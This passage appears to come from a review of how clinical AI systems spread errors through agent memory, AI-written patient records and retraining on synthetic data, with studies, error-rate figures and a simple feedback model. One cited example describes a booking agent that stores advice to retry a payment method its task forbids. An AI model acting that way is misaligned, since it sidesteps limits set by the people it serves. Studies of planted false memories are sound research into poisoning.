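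Stored errors can also do harm when a system doesn't reuse its own decisions. In another run, the researchers added random errors to the starting examples and prevented the agent from storing anything new. Its performance dropped within 500 tasks.

### Using later results to judge stored cases

The same study tested a way to remove bad records already in the store. Once the agent had retrieved a record at least five times, the program averaged the results of the tasks that had used it and deleted the record if the average was too low. The results of later tasks thus served as quality labels for earlier records, without extra labeling work.

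Deleting records based on results raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% when those results came from the answer key. Deleting rarely used records as well gave 42.9% with only 248 records left. When the results came from the model judge, deletion made almost no difference to EHRAgent (31.4% before, 32.0% after), and it lowered the accuracy of an agent that classifies network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. A poor judge can evidently do harm both by letting in bad records and by deleting good ones.

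A correct record can also have a low average. Some of the deleted records looked correct but had little influence on the agent's output, even for very similar questions. In the chest-pain example, suppose the assistant retrieves the man's case for five later patients and gets most of their diagnoses wrong. His stored diagnosis may be false, or it may be true but a poor guide to the patients who match it. The low average would be a good reason to check his troponin results. For a rare disease, though, five similar patients could take years to arrive.

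### A simple model of the loop

A small calculation shows how far errors can build up. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from a clinical study.

Suppose the assistant retrieves one stored case for each patient. Its answer is wrong 10% of the time if that case is correct and 70% of the time if it is wrong. If a share $w$ of the stored cases is wrong, the share of new answers that are wrong is

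$$e = 0.10(1-w) + 0.70w = 0.10 + 0.60w.$$

If the assistant stores every answer, its own answers eventually make up most of the store. The error rate stops changing when new answers are wrong as often as stored ones, so that $e = w$:

$$w = 0.10 + 0.60w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{0.10}{0.40} = 0.25.$$

An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time with a clean store ends up wrong 25% of the time when it reuses its own unvalidated decisions. The error rate stays below 100% because the assistant still answers correctly 30% of the time after retrieving a wrong case.

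The rise is slow if the store never deletes anything. For a store that starts with $n_0$ correct cases and grows to $n$, the share of wrong cases is approximately

$$w = 0.25\left[1 - \left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{0.4}\right].$$

This gives 6% when the store has doubled, 15% when it is ten times its original size and 21% when it is a hundred times its original size. An audit soon after launch would find a low figure, which could be falsely reassuring.

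Now suppose that reviewers remove 80% of the wrong answers before anyone can retrieve them, and never remove a correct one. Of the new answers, $0.2e$ are wrong and stay, and $1-e$ are correct and stay. The share of wrong cases in the store becomes

$$w = \frac{0.2e}{0.2e + (1 - e)} = \frac{0.2e}{1 - 0.8e}.$$

Substituting $e = 0.10 + 0.60w$ and rearranging gives

$$0.48w^2 - 0.80w + 0.02 = 0,$$

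whose only solution between 0 and 1 is $w \approx 0.025$. Stored errors settle near 2.5%, and wrong answers near $0.10 + 0.60 \times 0.025$, or 11.5%.

If 25% of answers were wrong, removing 80% of the errors once would leave 6.25% of the remaining answers wrong. The share falls further, to 2.5%, because a cleaner store also leads to fewer new errors. Reviewers who caught only half of the errors would still reduce stored errors to about 8% and wrong answers to about 15%. These figures apply if review happens before the next search. If review takes a month, the assistant can copy a wrong case many times before it is removed.

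Validated cases also limit the loop if the search returns them often enough. Let $a$ be the error rate after a correct case, $b$ the error rate after a wrong one, and $g$ the share of searches that return a validated case, which the model assumes is always correct. The rest return one of the assistant's own answers, so wrong answers settle at

$$e = \frac{a}{1 - (b-a)(1-g)}.$$

The table keeps $a$ at 10% and varies the other two.

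| Wrong after a wrong case ($b$) | Wrong answers with no validated cases | Wrong answers when half of searches return one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 14% | 12% |
| 70% | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% |

In the top row, the assistant is no more likely to be wrong after a wrong case than after a correct one, so the loop is harmless. In the bottom row, it copies every wrong case. Without outside outcomes, the store eventually fills with errors because each mistake produces more and none disappears. If half of the searches return a validated case, errors level off at 18% even for this assistant. A loop is nearly harmless when the model copies errors only weakly or when outside outcomes keep arriving. Ranking validated cases first helps by raising $g$, but only if there are enough of them.

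*RoMeRL* (2026) uses a similar calculation for memories in which new entries replace old ones. If each update corrects a wrong entry with probability at least $\lambda$, the entry stays wrong for at most $1/\lambda$ updates on average. Here, the assistant answers correctly 30% of the time after a wrong case, so an error would last about 3.3 rounds of copying on average.

### How strongly models copy stored errors

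The most important input to this model is how often a wrong case leads to a wrong answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They gave language models stored records about real facts, such as capital cities, with false answers planted among them. When every retrieved record had a false answer, the language models gave a false answer 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well beforehand and 41% for those they knew best. Replacing 70% with 41% in the simple model lowers the error rate at which it settles from 25% to 14.5%.

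*MemDoctor* (2026) tested an assistant with a memory of long conversations containing images. Planting wrong values in its memory raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. Without feedback on its answer, the model detected no error in two-thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the cited record seemed to support the answer.

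An agent's memory can cause failures even when the records in it are correct. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model acting as judge attributed 52% of the failures to a stored item the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures, the item itself was wrong. Validation would not have prevented another 32%, in which the agent applied a valid item to the wrong situation, misused it, or followed it when a better one was available.

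None of these tests measures copying by a diagnostic assistant. The woman's own symptoms, ECG and troponin give the assistant evidence from outside the store, which should weaken copying. Copying would probably be strongest early in her visit, when the ECG is inconclusive and the troponin result is not back.

### The same starting store can lead to opposite results

In the simple model, the error rate settles at the same level wherever it starts. Chen and colleagues found that real loops can be much less predictable.

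In the main experiment, each run concerned one invented fact, such as a financial figure for a company that doesn't exist. The store began with ten records, nine of which had one digit wrong. The model received eight records chosen at random and answered a question about the fact, and the program added the answer to the store. This happened 150 times, and no records were deleted.

Of 220 runs across five models, 173 ended with more than 51% of the store wrong, usually with nearly all of it wrong. In 39 runs, the store lost most of its errors and finished less than 31% wrong. Only eight runs ended in between. In two runs of the same model, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. The model happened to answer the first question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other. One store finished 7% wrong and the other 99% wrong.

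Average copying rates did not predict these outcomes. In four of the five models, the average pull at the start was towards the truth, yet the false value still took over in 68% to 82% of their runs. The first few answers seem to matter a lot, but Chen and colleagues could not explain why. Stronger models were also affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

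They also tested several remedies:

- **Adding true records.** The false value took over in 47% of runs without any added truths. The same number of true records reduced this to 40% when they arrived late, 33% when they were evenly spaced and 20% when they came first.
- **Requiring agreement with the store.** A rule that admitted only answers matching the majority of stored records left the store 99.3% wrong for every model, because it rejected the correct answers.
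- **Marking where a record came from.** This had no effect unless the mark was related to whether the record was true.

The last result is another reason to keep AI involvement and validation in separate fields.

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) checks whether the original source supports a fact before storing it, instead of relying on agreement among most stored records. That check could not settle the man's diagnosis until his test results were in his file.

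The percentages from this experiment won't carry over to a hospital. The question was about an invented company, so the answer could come only from the store, and most stores don't start out 90% wrong. Chen and colleagues also chose records at random in these runs, and when they switched to ranking by similarity, the rate at which the false value took over changed by 50 percentage points in one setting.

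The uneven outcomes may still matter for a case base, because each kind of presentation has its own group of similar cases. An overall error rate of 25% could mean that the assistant handles most presentations well but gets a few wrong almost every time. A hospital would notice this only if it measured errors separately for each presentation. Validating the first few cases of each kind would also make sense, since later answers may follow them.

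### Error reproduction

Some systems condense their past cases into general rules, as the diagnostic agent SEA does with the cases it evicts. Suppose a clinical assistant writes the rule "chest pressure with an inconclusive ECG usually means infarction". It applies the rule to 50 patients and stores their cases with that diagnosis. A doctor then notices the mistake and deletes the rule, but the 50 cases remain. The next time the assistant summarises its cases, those 50 still fit the deleted rule, so it may write the same rule again.

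In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a process they call error reproduction. An incorrect stored rule influences what the agent does, the agent's actions become part of its history, and the agent infers a new rule with the same error from that history. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the history or any rules already derived from it. The error's influence isn't necessarily permanent, because someone can delete the later rules or prevent the agent from using the affected cases.

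*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives an example of an agent misreading its own failure. A booking task forbids paying for a change with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay with them, and the system rejects the payment. The agent then stores advice to retry the steps in a different order, so the stored lesson still recommends the forbidden payment.

Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory on three sets of tasks: household chores described in text, online shopping and simple science experiments. None is clinical. Three language models each went through ten rounds of practice, and after each round the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, the final success rates were:

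| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| No memory | About 41% |
| Rules and summaries only | 49.0% |
| Both rules and records of past attempts | 49.3% |
| Records of past attempts only | 53.5% |
| Records of past attempts, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

In the best design, the agent writes guidance for the current task when it seems useful, then discards it. It keeps a record of what it did and whether it succeeded. Every kind of memory gave better average results than no memory, so the paper's title is more negative than its results. But adding stored rules to the records of past attempts lowered average success by about four points.

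In a more direct comparison, the agent wrote guidance in both conditions, and the only difference was whether it kept that guidance. Discarding it gave better results in all four settings tested. With one model, the agent succeeded on 54.7% of the household tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With a stronger model, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different test. An agent's accuracy was 76.6% when it kept its raw records and 43.2% when it repeatedly rewrote them into general lessons. Small mistakes in each rewrite carried over into the next.

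Both studies show that stored rules can reduce performance, but this could happen without error reproduction. A rule may be too general, or may take up space that a useful example could have filled. Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction by tracing each new rule to its ancestors, the stored rules that were in the prompt during the attempts that led to it. They flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest difference was 55 percentage points.

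This is weak evidence of causation. An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make those rules and their descendants look bad even if they were correct. The researchers do not report how many rules were in each group, and they describe the audit as observational. The main reason to believe that errors reproduce is therefore that the mechanism is plausible.

Their test of deliberately wrong rules shows how much a rule's content matters, though it doesn't measure reproduction either. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. With wrong rules, it completed about one fewer task than with no rules and about six fewer than with correct ones.

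Having another model vet the rules produced mixed results. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule before the agent stored it, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to the design that normally discards its guidance and works from past cases lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

For a clinical case base, it would be safer to keep the cases and write summaries only when needed, but the 50 mislabelled patients would still be in the store, and later summaries would still draw on them. Whoever deletes the rule also has to find the cases decided under it, which is possible only if each record lists what was in the prompt at the time. Deleting those cases can also remove information the system needs. *StateWise* (2026) found that removing a wrong record made an agent less harmful but left it without information it needed to finish the task, and that replacing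 the record with verified evidence worked much better.

### Doctor agents that learn from known answers

MedEvoEval, Zhang's simulated clinic, shows how a doctor agent can develop when it receives an outside answer after every case, but it does not test the effect of storing records unchecked.

The agent went through the same 500 cases four times, once without memory and three times with a memory that kept growing. Zhang then tested it on 200 new cases.

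| Run | Diagnosis fully correct | Turns per case |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, no memory | 9.2% | 6.1 |
| Same cases, first pass with memory | 13.6% | 6.3 |
| Same cases, second pass | 27.6% | 5.7 |
| Same cases, third pass | 34.2% | 5.4 |
| 200 new cases, no memory | 26.0% | 6.6 |
| 200 new cases, with the accumulated memory | 29.5% | 5.7 |

Memory raised diagnostic accuracy by 25 percentage points on the repeated cases but by only 3.5 points on new ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. On the repeated cases, the agent may often have retrieved a card about the same patient. For new cases, there is stronger evidence that memory shortened the consultation.

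By the end of the third pass, the memory held 312 records of successful cases, 1,188 corrections and 3,000 rule cards. The agent improved even though about four in five cases had ended in failure. The result was very different in the EHRAgent run that stored everything, where most of the new records were also wrong. In MedEvoEval, each failure entered the memory as a correction. The agent also kept most of what it had learned earlier. When Zhang retested it on earlier groups of cases, its score fell by an average of only 0.009 on a 0-to-1 scale.

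Other medical systems with known answers to check against also learn from their mistakes. *LearnActCoder* (2026) assigns billing codes to hospital notes and keeps a structured memory of 1,028 mismatches from its learning phase. On 150 notes, its F1 score for procedure codes was 17.4% with this memory and 11.5% without it. Giving it the same errors as raw examples yielded only 12.1%, so the storage format mattered too.

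*MedExpMem* (2026) also checks whether its stored notes do harm. The agent diagnoses a set of teaching cases without memory, and the system writes a note about each mistake. The agent then diagnoses all the cases again with the notes. If a note turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, the system revises the note. A hospital could run the same check on past patients with confirmed diagnoses, which would catch notes that are true of one patient but misleading for others.

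All three systems get a reference answer for every case they learn from, but an emergency department does not get one for every patient. If the man with chest pressure goes home after a single normal troponin test and never comes back, "myocardial infarction" could remain in his record uncorrected.

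## AI-written text in the patient record

A London man discovered a false diagnosis in his record after he received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He was healthy, in his mid-20s, and had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that the invitation presumably came from an AI-generated summary.

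This loop runs through one patient's notes instead of a shared case base. Anyone who later opens the record can act on a mistake in it. A language model that summarises the record can repeat the mistake in its summary, which then becomes part of the record.

### The London case

The tool, Annie, suggests codes and a summary for documents that arrive at a general practice, and a member of staff reviews them before filing. Events went roughly as follows:

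1. The man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.
2. At around the same time, a summary by Annie appeared in his record. It didn't mention tonsillitis. It listed chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes and doses for several drugs. None of this was true of him.
3. A medical summariser, who condenses incoming documents for the record, noticed the mistake and began a corrected version.
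4. Something distracted the summariser, who then saved the original version by accident.
5. The man received the screening invitation and took it for an administrative error.
6. The next day, at a routine blood test, a nurse questioned the diagnosis. The two of them went through his record and found the AI summary.

Steps 3 and 4 come from the NHS's account. Its representative, Dr Matthew Noble, called the incident a one-off human error and said that a person reviews every document before filing it. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both could be right, because the reviewer caught the mistake, but the correction depended on the same person saving the right version, and apparently nobody compared the saved text with the hospital's letter.

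Some of the errors were obvious without any medical knowledge. The summary gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City", with an invented postcode. These look like placeholders from a sample document, so the summary may not have been based on the man's letter. Anima Health, the company behind Annie, did not answer Nolan's questions, so this is a guess. A simple program could have rejected the summary because of the postcode. Another could have checked for a blood test supporting the diabetes diagnosis before the invitation went out.

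The entry was labeled with Annie as its source, which helped the man trace it but didn't stop the invitation. A person had also signed it off, in a sense, by saving it, but had meant to approve a different text.

### Error rates of AI scribes

One case can't show how often AI-written text is wrong. Better figures are available for AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note.

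The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the tests the province used to choose 20 approved AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the speakers had said. Nine of the 20 scribes fabricated information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one test, including six that did so in both.

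These are shares of products, not notes, so "12 of 20" doesn't mean that 60% of notes named the wrong drug. Only the mental-health figures can be roughly converted to notes, and they imply that about 23 of the 40 notes lacked key details. Vendors also produced the notes offline, so they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy made up only 4% of the total score, and a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval.

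*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated AI-drafted notes from their own consultations with real patients in the summer of 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. In 5.3%, the physician judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One such error was a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

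Physicians could correct these drafts before signing them, but 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data entered the record unchanged. If physicians left good and bad drafts unedited equally often, about 0.8% of all notes, or around 60 of the 7,545 in the pilot, would be unedited and contain a potentially serious error. The number of notes that entered the record with such an error could be lower, because physicians are presumably more likely to leave a good draft alone, or higher, because an edited note can still contain the original error.

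A scribe's measured error rate can depend as much on how reviewers count errors as on the scribe itself. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of other AI calls then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this strict check in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowered the figure to 24.8%, and a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided some of those inventions. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the errors; one upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld 12 of 12.

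Fox and colleagues then gave the reviewing model a more lenient instruction on a sample of the notes, and the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

Some of the errors would be hard to notice later. Two of the three scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording didn't capture the patient's answer about allergies, but the scribe entered a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted that entry might withhold it.

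In England, patients have found some errors that staff missed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes an account from a patient, herself a healthcare professional, who spotted a misdiagnosis in an AI summary. The provider corrected it and told her it was a typo. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes what seems to be the same case, in which the test result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, and the scribe left out "null".

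Healthwatch England polled 4,039 adults about their attitudes and collected accounts from 44 people who chose to respond, but it did not measure an error rate. Thirty of the 44 had been to an appointment with a scribe, and "a small number" reported errors in their records (*Full Public Committee Papers*, 2026).

Doctors' reports are no substitute for an audit either. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found written feedback on only 467 of 50,123 consultations at one large US hospital system, and 415 of the 470 doctors had left none. Medication errors were the largest group of safety-related comments (18.5%). Such comments can show what kinds of error occur, but they don't include errors that doctors correct without leaving feedback.

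These figures would be more informative alongside an error rate for notes that doctors write themselves. Fox and colleagues cite one comparison, by a scribe vendor, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes from the same consultations. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026), 32% of 141 British GPs who used scribes said they found errors often or always, yet 55% rated the notes better than standard documentation. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. A case for banning AI notes would depend on which makes more errors, but there is reason to check the notes either way.

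### How an unsupported diagnosis spreads from note to summary

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether a language model will repeat a mistake that is already in the record. They studied a subtle mistake they call a diagnostic overcall, in which a note lists a possible diagnosis that the record doesn't support. For example, a patient might keep asking whether a cancer has returned, and the doctor might note that this is unlikely only to address the patient's question. A model could then write that doctors are still investigating whether the cancer has returned.

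Liu and colleagues used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that also supplied the EHRAgent questions. They created each test in four steps:

1. They chose a diagnosis that was absent from the patient's record. A "related" diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and an "unrelated" one rarely does.
2. A language model reworded one passage from a doctor's or nurse's note without changing its meaning. This was the control version.
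3. The same model added the chosen diagnosis to the reworded passage as a possibility, neither confirmed nor ruled out.
4. Another model, the reader, summarised the hospital stay twice, once from each version of the record.

The propagation rate is the share of admissions in which the added diagnosis appeared only in the second summary:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i^{+}\,(1 - m_i)$$

Here $m_i^{+}$ is 1 if the summary of the altered record mentions the diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_i$ is the same for the control. The subtraction removes diagnoses that the reader would have mentioned anyway.

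| Reader | Related diagnoses | Unrelated diagnoses | Accuracy rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

Liu and colleagues left one of the study's seven readers out of this test because it also scored the summaries. For the main reader, the difference between related and unrelated diagnoses could be due to chance.

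The two readers rated most accurate on unaltered records repeated the most overcalls. A more thorough summary probably includes more of what is in the notes, true or not, so a better model may make this problem worse.

The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as "possible", and at most 0.6% presented it as confirmed. The prompt had told the reader to preserve any uncertainty in the notes and add no diagnoses of its own. The summaries accurately reflected the record, but the record was wrong, so a link back to the source note would not expose the mistake.

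Standard quality scores didn't reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues compared the summaries on text similarity and on ratings by another model. Only two of 70 comparisons showed a difference distinguishable from zero, and both differences were tiny. One extra phrase hardly changes the average score of a long summary, even if a clinician orders a scan because of it.

When a different model wrote the overcalls, the main reader repeated only 10.2% of the related ones and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. That model's insertions were shorter, typically five or six words instead of 16. Insertions of similar length spread at similar rates, so a brief aside may be less likely to spread than a full sentence.

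A clinician among the researchers reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. Only 14 of the 24 insertions were genuine overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable possibilities for that patient, perhaps because the program checked only for a condition's official name and a few synonyms. Seven of the 14 overcalls appeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

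Liu and colleagues chose half of the sample from pairs in which the diagnosis had spread, so the "seven of 14" doesn't estimate how often overcalls spread. It does show that the effect wasn't limited to badly chosen insertions. But the overall rates of 24.6% and 16.1% include many insertions that a clinician would not call mistakes.

The data were also artificial, because MIMIC-III predates language-model notes and a model had to write all the AI text. About 95% of the main model's insertions used the official title of a diagnosis code, which isn't how clinicians usually write. The study also tested only one round of the loop of reading and writing.

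A false possibility stays in the original note, so each new summary may repeat it. As a rough estimate, if each summary had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating it, the probability that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.754^3$, or 57%, for three summaries and 76% for five. Summaries by the same model are unlikely to be independent, which would lower these figures, but a diagnosis that already appears in one summary may be more likely to reach the next.

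The original note for the man with chest pressure might say "possible myocardial infarction". His troponin stays flat, and his doctors mark the diagnosis as refuted in the structured field. If nobody amends the note, a model that reads only the text could still list a possible infarction at his next visit.

### AI authorship and the content of notes

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI text without deliberate mistakes does harm. They inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the same patient records until the additions made up 5% to 50% of the text. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of either text copied from earlier human notes or generic template text.

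The AI summaries made the readers' output slightly worse. When inserted text made up a quarter of the record, all seven readers produced summaries less similar to the doctor's own with AI text than with copied human text, by 0.66 to 1.13 points on a 100-point scale. This difference was about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. The readers' summaries also became longer and contained more statements that were not in the doctor's version.

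The readers might have responded badly to AI wording, or the AI summaries might have contained a less useful selection of facts. To separate these explanations, a model was used to reword the copied human notes while keeping every finding and its level of certainty, so that the notes had AI wording but human content.

| Share of the record inserted | Reworded human notes, compared with the originals | AI summaries, compared with reworded human notes |
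|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| 25% | −0.07 | −0.59 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.92 |

The numbers are changes in the main reader's similarity score. Rewording the notes had no detectable effect on this score, but replacing the reworded notes with AI summaries lowered it every time. Across eight measures and three amounts of text, rewording made a detectable difference in only two of 24 comparisons, one for the worse and one for the better. The problem was therefore the content of the AI summaries rather than AI authorship itself.

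### Training new models on AI-written records

Errors can also spread through training, though more slowly. If a hospital or vendor trains a new model on records that contain AI text, the new model can learn the earlier model's mistakes and omissions.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, simulated this with radiology reports, clinical notes and X-ray images. They trained a model on real data and used it to generate synthetic data. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic data alone, used that copy to generate the next set, and repeated the process for four generations. Because they started from a fresh copy each time, any decline came from the data and not from training one model for too long.

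In one test, based on 216,307 chest X-ray reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. By the fourth generation, the sampled reports no longer mentioned rare findings such as masses, nodules or fractures, though they still mentioned common ones such as pneumonia. A model tends to generate common patterns slightly too often and rare ones slightly too seldom, and the next generation learns from that imbalance.

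In another test, the models wrote reports from real chest X-rays but learned only from text written by the previous generation of models. Even with real images, the false reassurance rate, meaning how often a report stated "no acute findings" despite a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

The results for individual diseases are less reliable. Detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another the models reported it in 95% of all images, up from 34%. He and colleagues attribute the rise to hallucination, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with reports describing 95% of the same images as normal.

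Two physicians also edited 100 synthetic discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% in the next generation and 87.6% in the two generations after that. Quality clearly declined, but even the first model was not very useful, because more than half of its text had to be changed.

The main experiments trained each new generation only on synthetic text, a much harsher condition than a real hospital's mixture, which includes notes clinicians wrote themselves and AI drafts they corrected. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual. Their tests of remedies suggest how much the mixture matters. The table gives each model's perplexity on real reports, a measure of how badly it predicts them, so lower is better.

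| Training text for each generation | Perplexity after four generations |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with a quality filter | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

The starting model scored about 5.4. Adding more synthetic text worsened the decline, but making a quarter of the reports real prevented most of it. Variety was harder to preserve. With 25% real data, the generated reports used only 43 different words, or 93 with the filter, compared with thousands at the start. He and colleagues found the most consistent protection when three-quarters of the data were real.

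The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, along with the most unusual real reports, to keep rare cases in the training set. For images, filtering made 25% real data almost as effective as 50%. But resemblance to real text is not evidence that a report is true, so a typical-looking note with a false diagnosis of diabetes would probably pass.

He and colleagues also recommend permanently labelling AI text in patient records, so that developers can limit how much of it they train on. This would cover the London summary, which named its source, but not a note by a doctor who read "possible infarction" in an AI summary and restated it in her own words.

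## Checking, promoting and withdrawing stored records

The man's "myocardial infarction" stays provisional until somebody checks it, so the hospital needs to define what counts as a check. If the check supports the diagnosis, the hospital can promote the record, changing its status from unvalidated to validated. If the check contradicts the diagnosis, the hospital has to withdraw the record and deal with anything the assistant has since based on it.

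### What each check establishes

| Check | When the result arrives | Main cost | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | The same day | A few minutes of a busy clinician's time | A clinician accepted the text |
| Independent expert review | Often weeks later | Specialist time, usually from two or more people | Experts reached this diagnosis from the file |
| Test result | Hours for troponin, days for some biopsies | Often nothing extra, if the patient needed the test anyway | The presence or absence of what the test measures |
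| Follow-up | Two weeks to a year | Staff time, and some patients never reply | What happened to the patient afterwards |

Sign-off works best when clinicians can compare the text with something they already know. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed dictated notes. A doctor who was in the room can spot a wrong word, but omissions are harder to notice. A doctor who signs before the troponin result comes back doesn't yet know whether the diagnosis is right. In simulations, editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes.

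Expert review takes longer. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to read a consultation and the patient's history, compare several AI-written notes and write scoring criteria. This took a median of 18 minutes per case. Each set of criteria cost about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and $0.02 when a language model did. Judging a diagnosis is a different task, but 18 minutes is a usable first estimate for planning.

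Experts who work from a patient's file can judge only what is in it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. An on-site physician examined the same patient and rated both plans without knowing which was which. For 59 patients, academic doctors also rated the plans from the written notes.

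The share of plans in which the academic doctors found errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after revision. For the same 59 patients, the on-site physicians' ratings improved by only 3.6 points, which could be chance. The health workers reported that the feedback helped them give better care in 95% of encounters. It isn't clear which doctors were right, since the academics had more training but the physicians had met the patients. A record marked "expert-reviewed" should therefore state what information the experts had.

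Patient outcomes at follow-up can also disagree with expert review. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), independent physicians rated a sample of visits at a chain of Kenyan clinics and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had an AI adviser. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients in Kenya and counted expert-confirmed treatment failures within 14 days. ReachMD, a medical news outlet, reports failure rates of 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without, a difference that was not significant. Both results can be true because very few of these patients did badly with or without AI support, so a good recovery is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

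A hospital therefore needs a written promotion rule for each important diagnosis. For infarction, the rule could require either a changing troponin level and evidence that the heart muscle was short of blood, or agreement between two adjudicators. Neither sign-off alone nor the passage of time would be enough, so the man's record stays provisional if no evidence arrives.

### Unchanged notes in the Kenyan clinics

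Counting a record as confirmed because a clinician has seen it and left it unchanged could go badly wrong, as an earlier evaluation at the same chain of clinics shows. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. In each case, a clinician had written a note and pressed a button for advice from GPT-4o.

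Clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 917 encounters (62%). They had written these notes themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often clinicians accept AI drafts. In 362 of the 917 (39%), reviewers found a safety concern in the note and judged the model's advice about it useful, but the clinician kept the original plan. A program that promoted every unchanged note would therefore have validated at least 362 notes with safety concerns. Across all the notes with safety concerns, the most common concern was an unsuitable drug, and about one in five notes had an incorrect diagnosis.

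Changing the note did not guarantee that it was safe, either. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the model's responses (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the final documentation, in full or in part. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

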